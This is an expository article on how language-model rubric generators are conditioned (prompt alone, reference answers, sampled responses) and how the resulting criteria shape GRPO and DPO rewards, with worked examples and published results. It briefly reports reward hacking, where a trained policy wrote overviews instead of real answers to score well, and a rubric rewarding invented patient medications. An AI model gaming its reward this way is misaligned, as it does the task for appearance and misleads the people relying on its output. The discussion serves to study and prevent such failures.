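# Writing Grading Rubrics for AI Training from the Prompt Alone, from Reference Answers or from Sampled Responses

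## What a rubric generator is shown, and why it matters

In language model training, a rubric is a list of criteria for grading responses to one prompt. Developers use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Software can calculate the reward when a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or a computer program. It can't check medical advice, a letter or a research summary in this way, so a second language model grades the response against a rubric instead.

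Each prompt needs its own criteria, and training sets can contain tens of thousands of prompts, so a language model, called the rubric generator, usually writes the rubrics instead of people. The generator always receives the prompt. Some developers also give it a reference answer, which is an answer they treat as good, written by an expert or a stronger model. Others give it sampled responses, which are answers drawn from the policy or another model. These inputs affect which criteria end up in the rubric, and the reward depends on those criteria.

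### From criteria to a reward

The generator writes the criteria and attaches a weight to each. Another language model, the judge, then reads a response and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The term $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a response meets the first and last, its reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward this way, and *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) applies the same formula to checklists, which are rubrics of yes/no questions. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable across prompts with rubrics of different lengths.

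In some systems, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns a single overall score, rather than scoring each criterion and summing the results. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It avoids a separate judge call for every criterion but hides how much each one contributed, so the arithmetic below applies strictly only to the explicit sum.

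The reward still has to change the policy. In a table of rubric-based methods, Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list one training algorithm more often than any other: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses (64 in that work, often 8 or 16 in work with rubrics), and each response gets a reward. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for response $i$,

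$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect; GRPO uses the group average in its place. What counts is therefore how a response compares with its siblings, and a reward of 0.9 pushes a response down if the others got 0.95.

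The other recurring method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), and needs no fresh samples from the policy while it trains. The policy $\pi$ minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

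where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from it. In effect each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it does so most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. A rubric enters by supplying the labels: the judge scores both responses, and the higher scorer becomes the preferred one.

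### Three things a generator can be given

Write $G$ for the generator and $R$ for the rubric it produces. Because a language model samples its output, a rubric is a draw from a probability distribution, and the difference between the approaches is what stands to the right of the bar:

- prompt-only rubric: $R\sim G(\cdot\mid x)$
- reference-conditioned rubric: $R\sim G(\cdot\mid x,\,y^*)$, where $y^*$ is a reference answer
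- response-conditioned rubric: $R\sim G(\cdot\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)$, where the $y_i$ are sampled responses

Given only the instruction "Write a note asking my upstairs neighbour to keep the noise down," a rubric generator might list what any reader would expect: the note mentions the noise, makes a clear request, stays civil and is short.

If the generator is also given a reference answer in which the writer explains that they start work early, proposes quiet after ten and leaves a phone number, it can turn each of these into a criterion. The rubric becomes more specific and probably more useful to a judge, but a good note that invites the neighbour down for coffee to talk it over would lose points.

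Finally, suppose the generator receives four drafts from the policy and an instruction to find what separates good drafts from bad. All four are civil, and none leaves a way to reply. Two name a time after which quiet matters, and two don't. The obvious criterion is "names a time". The generator may never include civility or a way to reply in the rubric, because the drafts don't differ on either.

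Zhou and Tan's taxonomy groups prompt-only and reference-conditioned generators as "direct" and separates them from "contrastive" generators, which compare candidate responses. That grouping makes sense for organizing software. It is less suited to studying what a rubric leaves out, because a reference answer is also a response that the generator has read. The coffee invitation shows why reference-conditioned generators deserve their own category.

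The categories can also overlap in practice. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, point out that a generator that receives only the instruction when in use may have been trained on rubrics that a larger model wrote after comparing responses. They suspect that such a generator inherits the slant of those rubrics.

### Why a criterion that never varies teaches nothing

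The way GRPO computes advantages gives a good reason to write criteria from the differences between responses. If we grade the four earlier drafts on three equally weighted criteria, every draft meets A (stays civil), none meets B (leaves a way to reply), and two meet C (names a time).

| Draft | A | B | C | Reward, all three criteria | Reward, C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
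| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

With all three criteria, the mean reward is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 1/6. Drafts 1 and 2 score 1/6 above the mean, so their advantage is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1, and drafts 3 and 4 get −1. With C alone, the mean is still 1/2, but the standard deviation and each draft's distance from the mean are both 1/2, so the advantages are still 1, 1, −1, −1. A and B are constant criteria, meaning that each is met by every response in the group or by none. Deleting them doesn't change what the policy learns from this group.

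In general, a constant criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it. Its weight remains in the denominator of the reward formula, but it shrinks the gaps between rewards and the standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. *RuACT* (2026) states this result and notes that the cancellation is very slightly inexact, because implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

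Much the same holds for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. A criterion that both responses in a pair meet is such a term for that pair. Deleting it also changes the scale of the scores, but not which response scores higher.

Much of a typical rubric is idle in this sense. *RuACT* tracked 122,768 combinations of a prompt and a criterion while training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with eight responses per prompt. In 35.69% of them all eight responses met the criterion and in 25.19% none did, so about 61% of the grading had no effect on the update. If all the responses to a prompt get the same total reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues checked 100 fixed prompts at intervals during one training run and found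 this in 27 to 32% of groups up to step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000. They note that the cause may be a weak rubric or a policy whose responses have become too similar, and one can't tell which from the rewards alone.

The cancellation depends on dividing by the standard deviation, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that this division gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards barely differ. The remedy is to leave out the denominator, so that the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it. In the example, the advantages would then be ±1/6 with three criteria and ±1/2 with one. This strengthens the case for removing the two constant criteria, because they reduce the signal to a third of its strength.

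Several systems remove criteria that don't distinguish between responses. The generator prompt in *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) includes the line "Exclude rubrics applying equally to all responses". *EvoRubric* (2026) removes criteria during training once every response satisfies them.

### What a deleted criterion can no longer do

All of this concerns a single group of responses at a single moment. The policy then changes, and the next group may differ on exactly the points where the last one agreed. Suppose that some steps later the four drafts look like this:

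| Draft | A: civil | B: way to reply | C: names a time | Advantage, all three criteria | Advantage, C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Draft 1 now reads something like "Quiet after ten or I call the landlord." The shortened rubric rewards it for naming a time, although it is the first draft to turn hostile. Draft 4 is the first to leave a phone number, but the shortened rubric penalizes it. The full rubric gets both right. Criteria that made no difference in the earlier group now reverse the result for half the drafts in this one.

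Whether a criterion is constant depends on which responses are sampled. *RuACT* acknowledges that this applies to its own labels, which rest on eight responses each. In one test, it took criteria that none of eight responses had met and sampled 64 more responses from the same model, without any further training. At least one of the new responses met the criterion in 21% of cases.

Criteria that every response meets call for similar care. When all responses get the same verdict, *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats this only as a reason to review the criterion, since every response may correctly respect a required safety constraint or an instruction to leave the rest of a file unchanged. Whether to delete the criterion depends on what the task requires, not just on whether the verdicts vary.

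The practical harm from deleting criteria is less clear. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace criteria on which every response gets full marks, but keep those on which every response scores low, because a low score may point to a requirement that the policy has yet to meet. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and found that later scripts still largely satisfied the earlier requirements. So a policy doesn't necessarily unlearn a habit as soon as the reward for it disappears. It would be rash to assume the same of a safety constraint that applies to only one prompt in a thousand.

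### Narrowing and lock-in

Showing the generator answers may tie its criteria to what those answers already do. Narrowing is the loss of valid criteria, or of valid alternative answers, because the rubric was fitted to the answers its generator saw. The missing civility criterion is an example of the first kind of loss, and the penalized coffee invitation is an example of the second. Liu and Wang warn that criteria drawn from observed responses may overlook requirements that all of those responses satisfy or all of them violate. But Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that rubrics written from the task description alone can miss requirements and failure modes that become apparent only in attempted solutions. Experiments are needed to determine which loss is larger.

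The other question concerns instructions that people can reasonably understand in more than one way. The note to the neighbour might be about tonight's party, or about months of footsteps at six in the morning. Each of these is a reading, or interpretation of the instruction, and a criterion such as "asks for quiet tonight" assumes the first. A generator shown only the prompt chooses a reading itself. One shown a reference answer may adopt the reading of whoever wrote it, and one shown sampled responses may favour the reading the policy already produces most.

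Training can then make the choice hard to undo through lock-in, which means rewarding one reading until the policy stops producing the others. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that GRPO works only on behaviour that appears in the sampled group, so a reading that has dropped out of the samples gets no reward, even under a rubric that would reward it. Training can also discourage a reading that still appears. In the paper's worked example, two of four responses meet a criterion worth one point, but both do worse on the heavier criteria and each ends up with an advantage of −0.23, so the policy becomes less likely to do what the criterion was meant to encourage.

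Reinforcement learning of this kind often includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which Rafailov and colleagues credit with preserving variety and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. The penalty only slows the drift towards one reading, and does so whether or not the rubric picked the right one. We do not yet know which reading each kind of input leads the generator to choose, or whether the policy can still produce the others when training ends.

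## The checklist experiment: the instruction alone against candidate responses

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared two of these inputs by training the same policy in two separate runs. One run used "direct" checklists, written from the instruction alone. The other used "candidate-based" checklists, whose generator had also read several sampled responses, or candidate answers, to the instruction. In the terms used so far, direct checklists are prompt-only rubrics and candidate-based checklists are response-conditioned. The models date from 2024 and are weak by today's standards, but the design is still useful because both runs used the same instructions, judge and training method.

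### Two ways to write a checklist

The direct method comes from TICK, a 2024 technique by Jonathan Cook and others for evaluating responses and helping models revise them. It only prompts a language model to turn an instruction into yes/no questions. Developers still use this approach for training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), for example, gives its generator an instruction and asks it to consider edge cases and write an exhaustive checklist, on which every answer should be yes if and only if the response is correct.

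Viswanathan and colleagues worry that a checklist written this way may simply repeat the instruction in pieces. For the note to the upstairs neighbour, the questions might be whether the text is a note, whether it addresses the neighbour and whether it asks for less noise. These are fair questions, but almost any draft would pass all of them, so they wouldn't help a judge tell a good note from a poor one.

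The candidate-based method defines a requirement differently, as any aspect of an instruction whose absence from a response makes that response fail. It identifies these aspects from responses that might fail.

1. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction. Their different sizes should produce answers of different quality.
2. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the instruction and the answers and writes a checklist of all the possible ways to fail.
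3. The same large model gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

The 72-billion-parameter model also writes the direct checklists, so a difference between the two kinds can't come from a stronger generator.

Narrowing should be milder here than in a system that only contrasts the policy's samples with each other. In the earlier example, the generator looked for what separated good drafts from bad, and missed civility because all four drafts were civil. The second step here tells the generator to list every possible way to fail, so it could still include rudeness. The small models also widen the checklist. A model with half a billion parameters makes elementary mistakes that a 7-billion-parameter policy rarely makes, so the checklist can cover requirements that the policy's own samples would all meet. Later critics argue, however, that the candidates still bias the criteria.

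Viswanathan and colleagues applied the candidate-based method to 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They released the result as a dataset called WildChecklists.

### How the checklists rated

Before training anything, the team rated the checklists on four qualities. A checklist is natural if the instruction entails its items, and comprehensive if it covers most of what makes a response good. It is objective if its items are well suited to automatic checking, and atomic if each item concerns one aspect of quality. The team wanted objective and atomic checklists because earlier research had found that, in reinforcement learning, rewarding a bad response often does more harm than failing to reward a good one.

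The researchers wrote both kinds of checklist for InFoBench, a benchmark of detailed instructions. GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500 instructions without being told which method had produced each one. The researchers rated by hand the checklists for 50 instructions from the benchmark's easy set.

| Quality | Direct, GPT-4o | Candidate-based, GPT-4o | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, by hand |
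|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 88.0 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| Objectiveness | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 91.9 |
| Comprehensiveness | 69.2 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Atomicity | 98.6 | 99.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 40.6 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

Both sets of ratings favour the candidate-based checklists overall. The hand ratings are weak evidence, because they favour these checklists on 28 of 50 instructions (56%) and the instruction-only ones on 19 (38%), with three undecided. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. A split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's, 256 to 203, would occur less than 2% of the time.

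The hand ratings and GPT-4o's ratings agree in direction on every row except comprehensiveness, although the paper describes the direction as consistent between the two evaluations. On comprehensiveness, the candidate-based checklists gained 8 points by hand and lost 4.4 according to GPT-4o. This row bears most directly on the loss of valid criteria. Comprehensiveness should fall if candidates draw the generator's attention to the mistakes they happen to contain, which fits GPT-4o's ratings, and rise if they reveal requirements that the generator would otherwise have missed, which fits the hand ratings.

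The two evaluations used different instructions, which may explain the reversal. Candidates might help with easy instructions and hurt with hard ones, which have more requirements to forget. People and GPT-4o may also use different standards for comprehensiveness. They seem to do so for atomicity, where the methods are 22 points apart in the human ratings and 0.4 apart in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's scores for the 50 instructions that people rated would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

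Naturalness fell in both evaluations, by 1 point and 2.9 points. These drops are small, but they are relevant to the loss of valid alternative answers, because a criterion that doesn't follow from the instruction can penalize a response that does everything the user asked.

One WildChat user asked how dyspraxia, a condition that impairs coordination, affects the delivery of incident command in the fire service. The checklist has five items: the response explains this (weight 100), flows logically (90), covers multiple ways in which dyspraxia matters (80), avoids irrelevant information (75) and is concise (75). Only the first item restates the question. The others describe qualities many readers would like and give the judge more to assess, but the user asked for neither breadth nor brevity. A long, careful answer about the one effect that matters most at a fire could lose points on both.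 We can't tell from this example whether those items came from the candidate responses, since a generator might write "concise" without seeing any.

### The requirement added to every checklist

In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. For example, if a checklist requires a story to include a storm, a rescue and a reunion, a lenient judge might accept a paragraph that only describes a story with all three.

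They responded by adding one "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. To meet it, a response must directly address the request without excessive or off-topic information, in a tone that suits the context. Zhiqing Sun and others had met a similar problem in 2023 and added three hand-picked instructions to their reward model in every case.

Suppose a checklist has two items of weight 100, and the judge gives an overview 80 on each and a real answer 70 on each. The overview wins, 80 to 70. If the universal requirement is added, also with weight 100, and the overview gets 10 on it and the answer gets 90, the answer wins, 76.7 to 56.7. With nine ordinary items instead of two, however, the overview would still win, 73 to 72. A requirement with a fixed weight counts for less as the checklist grows, so this protection is weakest for the most detailed instructions.

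Reading candidate responses would probably not have revealed the problem in advance. The candidates came from models that had not yet been trained to satisfy these checklists and had no particular tendency to write overviews. An instruction also gives little hint that a model might describe an answer instead of writing it. The researchers found the missing criterion by training a policy and looking at its output.

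Every checklist received this addition, so even a direct checklist that only restated the instruction had one broad, handwritten question about relevance and tone. This may have made the two kinds of checklist more alike than the generator alone would have.

### From checklist to trained policy

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It produced two responses to each WildChat prompt. The judge, again the 72-billion-parameter model, scored each response on each item from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce noise.

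For any item that code could check exactly, the system also wrote a program and averaged its result with the judge's score, because language models are bad at counting letters or checking for keywords. Averaging the two can reduce the effect of either one's errors. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the program gave full marks both to a correct translation and to a garbled mixture of languages, while the judge, using the checklist, gave them 95.2 and 0. Without a checklist, the same judge had given both 100.

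In each pair, the researchers treated the response with the higher weighted average of item scores as preferred. They then kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item and trained the policy on them with DPO. This filter uses differences between responses without removing any criterion from a checklist. Selecting pairs by the difference in total score instead gave similar results, as long as the researchers didn't discard nearly all the data.

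They tested the two trained policies on three benchmarks. IFEval contains formatting instructions that software can check. InFoBench measures the share of an instruction's requirements that a response meets. FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction level by level. Its "soft" score is the share of constraints met, and its "hard" score is the share of responses that meet all of them.

| Policy | IFEval average | InFoBench | FollowBench, soft | FollowBench, hard |
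|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checklist training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Direct checklists | 76.9 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Candidate-based checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

On InFoBench, the policy gained about 6 points whichever checklists it learned from, even though raters had compared the checklists on InFoBench instructions and preferred the candidate-based ones. This may be because InFoBench scores responses requirement by requirement, so training on a checklist that mostly restates the requirements already targets what the benchmark measures. Having a checklist clearly mattered, since training with the same judge and no checklist gave 76.1, slightly below the starting point.

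The methods do differ on FollowBench. Candidate-based checklists raised the hard score by 3.9 points and the soft score by 1.8. Direct checklists raised the hard score by 1.4 points and did not change the soft score.

On IFEval, direct checklists made the policy slightly worse. The loss is probably larger than reported, because the four scores behind the direct average (74.3, 69.5, 81.5 and 77.9) have a mean of 75.8, not the printed 76.9. With the corrected average, direct training lowered the score by 1.5 points, and the gap between the methods is 2.8 points instead of 1.7. But Viswanathan and colleagues note that all their trained models varied moderately on IFEval and that slight differences are probably noise. They report one score per method and no spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell whether the 2.8-point gap is noise too.

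### Why the candidates might have helped

One of the paper's two explanations is that this kind of training depends on detailed, objective, high-quality checklists, and the candidate-based method produces more of them. The ratings give this some support, though the advantage in objectiveness was only 3.4 points when rated by hand and 0.8 when rated by GPT-4o.

The other is that the policy had already been trained to follow instructions. It would then learn little from a checklist that repeats the instruction, while a list of ways to fail would contain something new. If this is right, the gap should shrink for a model without such training. The researchers trained one, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and its IFEval average rose from 38.7 to 46.2. But they report no direct-checklist version of that run, so the prediction remains untested.

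The candidates may also have helped because they resembled the policy. All four came from the policy's model family, and the largest had the same number of parameters. They probably made similar mistakes, so a checklist built on them could describe this policy's weaknesses. If so, candidates from a different family should help less. According to the abstract of the conference version, training with checklist feedback also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, two models from other developers. Checklist feedback can therefore help models outside the Qwen family, but this result doesn't compare direct with candidate-based checklists.

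It is also unclear whether the direct generator saw only the instruction. The paper describes it as working from the instruction, but a footnote about a separate test says that the checklists there were written without any "ground truth" or output from other models, unlike in the method used for WildChat. In this project, the 72-billion-parameter model supplied the ground-truth responses. Zhou and Tan, who rebuilt both methods for their software library, give a reference answer to the direct version and to the main candidate-based version. If the original experiment did the same, it measured what candidates add to a reference answer, and neither set of checklists was written from the prompt alone. The comparison would still be evidence about the effect of candidates, but weaker evidence about how well a generator does with only the instruction.

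The benchmarks limit what the experiment can show about narrowing. All three test whether a response obeys stated constraints, and such tasks have few good alternatives for a fitted checklist to exclude. The harm would be easier to see on open questions with several good answers. The researchers did use two benchmarks of general conversation, on which the policy trained with candidate-based checklists improved from 51.3 to 54.6 (Arena-Hard) and from 33.5 to 36.2 (AlpacaEval), but the comparison with direct checklists doesn't include either one.

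### Evidence from ranking responses

A small test by Zhou and Tan suggests the opposite. They took 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better, and scored them using checklists that GPT-5 mini wrote, this time without a reference answer. TICK's checklists, written from the instruction alone, ranked the better response higher in 75 pairs and the worse one higher in 10, with 15 ties. Checklists written from candidate responses ranked the better one higher in 70 pairs and the worse one higher in 16, with 14 ties.

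A difference of five pairs in a hundred is too small to show that direct checklists are better, but candidate-based checklists did not show the advantage here that they had in training. This may be partly because the generator, GPT-5 mini, is newer than the Qwen model and may be able to predict likely failures without being given examples.

Preference accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a reward will train a policy. Viswanathan and colleagues found that Skywork-27B, a model trained to score responses, beat their checklists on RewardBench, including by 98.1 to 88.5 on reasoning questions. But when they used Skywork-27B to choose the preferred responses for training, the policy's hard score on FollowBench fell from 71.4 to 69.5.

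Whether candidate responses help may also depend on the question being graded. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues tested six ways of generating checklists with models of eight sizes. In pairwise comparisons, using checklists only for some questions tended to improve evaluation. Viswanathan and colleagues attached a checklist to every instruction, so their averages may include both cases where candidates help a great deal and cases where no checklist is needed.

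### Using the responses only to set the weights

The originators of TICK have since found a use for candidate responses that leaves the criteria alone. In DIVA, the method that Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, propose, each prompt has its own checklist, and the responses determine how much each item counts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the reward for response $i$ as

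$$R_i=\frac{\sum_j (V_j+\epsilon)\,G_{ij}}{\sum_j (V_j+\epsilon)}$$

where $G_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ meets item $j$ and 0 if not, $V_j$ is the variance of the verdicts on that item across the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. An item that half the responses meet has a variance of 0.25, the maximum. One that a single response in eight meets has a variance of about 0.11, and a constant criterion has a variance of zero.

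In the first group of notes to the neighbour, only "names a time" varied, so it receives almost all the weight. In the later group, one draft was hostile and another gave a phone number, so civility and a way to reply each have a variance of 0.1875, against 0.25 for naming a time. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the four drafts score 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.5. The hostile draft is therefore below the mean and the one with the phone number is above it, as they were under the full rubric but not the shortened one. Civility regained its weight because it was still on the checklist when a draft failed it.

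Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen3-8B, and better results than existing checklist methods. But the formula has no term for importance, so a safety requirement and a formatting preference count equally if the same number of responses meet them. Because the responses affect only the weights, they can't add a requirement that the generator left out of the checklist.

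## Rubrics written from reference answers: gains in medicine and the cost to other valid answers

A reference answer can supply requirements that a generator would otherwise miss, but it can also lead the generator to penalize good alternatives, such as the coffee invitation. *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared in July 2025 and later at ICLR 2026, gives the clearest measurement of the benefit, but the harm to good alternatives is harder to measure.

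### From an answer to a list of criteria

Gunjal and colleagues give the generator a question and a reference answer, and ask for 7 to 20 criteria that a judge can apply without outside knowledge. The generator sorts the criteria into four categories. "Essential" criteria cover facts and safety checks without which a response is invalid, "Important" ones cover reasoning and completeness, "Optional" ones cover style and extra depth, and "Pitfall" ones cover common mistakes. When the researchers add up separate verdicts on the criteria, they use fixed weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for these categories, in that order. They released two datasets made this way, one with about 20,000 medical questions and one with about 20,000 science questions. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

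One medical question gives test results for a 65 kg man whose blood has become dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full correction by multiplying his base deficit (a measure of how far the blood's acid balance is off) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends about 150 mEq, on the grounds that correcting everything at once is risky.

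The generator wrote seven criteria for this question. The two Essential ones require the response to use the formula and to recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The other five include explaining why the first dose is only partial and showing the steps of the calculation.

The figure of 780 follows from the question and the formula, but 150 doesn't, and the reference answer justifies it only as prudent and in line with guidelines. A response that recommended a different cautious dose, with good reasons, would fail an Essential criterion. The fixed weights for this rubric add up to 5.3, so the response would lose 1/5.3 of the reward, or about 19%.

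Other reference answers contribute much less to the rubric. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and its reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. The rubric again has seven criteria, but only one restates that answer. The rest, such as contrasting the polarity of the two solvents, must come from the question or from the generator's training.

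### What the reference added on HealthBench

Gunjal and colleagues measured the effect on training with HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. They set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and used 3,500 of the others to train Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt. In the runs with rubrics, the judge gave each response one overall rating based on the whole rubric.

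| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Prompt-only rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Reference-conditioned rubrics | 35.9% |

Showing the rubric generator a reference answer raised the score by 3.9 points. Imitating the expert answers gave the worst result in the table, and comparing responses directly with the reference answer did no better than using a rubric written without one. The paper describes even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than direct comparison, but the gap is only 0.3 points.

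The table has no margins of error, though the paper's other experiments give some idea of how much scores vary between runs. In another comparison, what appears to be the same reference-conditioned set-up scores 37.2%, and prompt-only rubrics from the same generator score 32.4%. If repeated runs can differ by a point or more, the 1.1-point lead over physician-written rubrics could be due to chance. The 3.9-point gain from references is probably real. Even so, the physicians' rubrics had no clear advantage, which is notable because the test itself uses physicians' rubrics.

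Reference answers seem to help less with predicting mistakes. Removing the Pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, while keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing a useful Pitfall criterion requires anticipating how the model will fail. An ideal answer gives little information about those failures, which is one reason to also show a rubric generator flawed responses.

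They also tested how well rubrics help a judge recognize the better of two responses. For about 3,000 HealthBench conversations, they took a clinician-approved answer and had OpenAI's o3 model write a worse version, for example by removing a safety warning. Rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better answer more often, and helped small judges most. Rubrics written with a reference answer did better than those written from the prompt alone, which did better than no rubric.

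However, this test favours the reference-conditioned rubrics. The better response in each pair was the clinician-approved answer, which the generator had probably read as its reference. A rubric that listed that answer's arbitrary details would pass the test easily. None of the pairs contained two good answers that took different approaches, so the test couldn't show whether the rubrics mark down valid alternatives.

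A stronger generator can make up for part of a missing reference. In a comparison of generators, o3-mini with references again led with 35.9%. Without references, the policy's scores were:

| Generator, without references | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

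Without reference answers, switching the rubric generator from o3-mini to GPT-4o closed about half the gap to reference-conditioned rubrics. Size alone didn't predict performance, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers didn't try GPT-4o with references, so we can't tell whether a better generator benefits less from them or writes better rubrics with any input. These generators are all old now, and a current model may already contain much of the information the expert answers supplied, in which case the 3.9-point gain from references would be smaller today.

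### A reference made from the policy's own answers

The HealthBench result suggests that expert knowledge made the difference, and Gunjal and colleagues interpret it that way. But a generator with a reference also has a complete answer to work from, whoever wrote it. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, a paper that first appeared in September 2025, removed the expert and kept the answer. Their method has four steps:

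1. The policy answers a prompt eight times.
2. A frozen copy of the policy, as it stood before training, reads the eight answers and merges them into one.
3. The frozen copy reads the merged answer and writes at least five yes/no criteria from it.
4. GPT-4o judges each of the eight answers against the criteria, and GRPO uses the share of criteria met as the reward.

The merged answer serves as the reference, though no expert or stronger model wrote it. The method therefore falls between this report's reference-answer and sampled-response categories, because its criteria come from a single model answer built from sampled responses.

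Training with rubrics written from merged answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's HealthBench score from 0.29 to 0.38, while training with rubrics written from the question alone raised it to 0.34. Each score has a standard error of about 0.01, so the choice of test conversations is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers made this comparison with only one model.

The gain of 0.04 is almost the same as the 3.9 points that expert references added for Gunjal and colleagues, so a generator can gain this much from an answer that no expert helped write. Llama's own merged answers scored only 0.32 in one evaluation and 0.35 in another, below what the policy eventually reached by training on criteria drawn from them.

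Not every reference answer seems to help. In another run, the reference was whichever of the policy's eight answers was most predictable to the model. The resulting policy scored 0.33, no better than with rubrics written from the question alone. The gain may therefore come from merging the answers, perhaps because all eight together mention more of the points that earn credit on HealthBench than any one does.

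Jayalath and colleagues also compared their rubrics with the physicians' rubrics as training rewards:

| Policy | Before training | Rubrics from merged answers | Physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Physicians' rubrics were better for one model, worse for another and equal for the third. This makes it hard to argue that expertise is necessary for good scores on this benchmark. Expertise may still have contributed to the gain in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the policy and the generator were different. To find out, someone would have to train one policy twice with the same generator, once with the generator's own merged answers as references and once with an expert's.

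Average scores can also hide mistakes that an expert would catch. In one prompt, a user asks for a hospital admission note about a stroke patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Qwen 3 4B's rubric requires the note to also list a statin and record that the patient had no chest pain or recent falls. The user mentioned none of these details, so the rubric rewards a policy for inventing them. An expert is less likely to make up a patient's medication, although an expert's reference can also be wrong.

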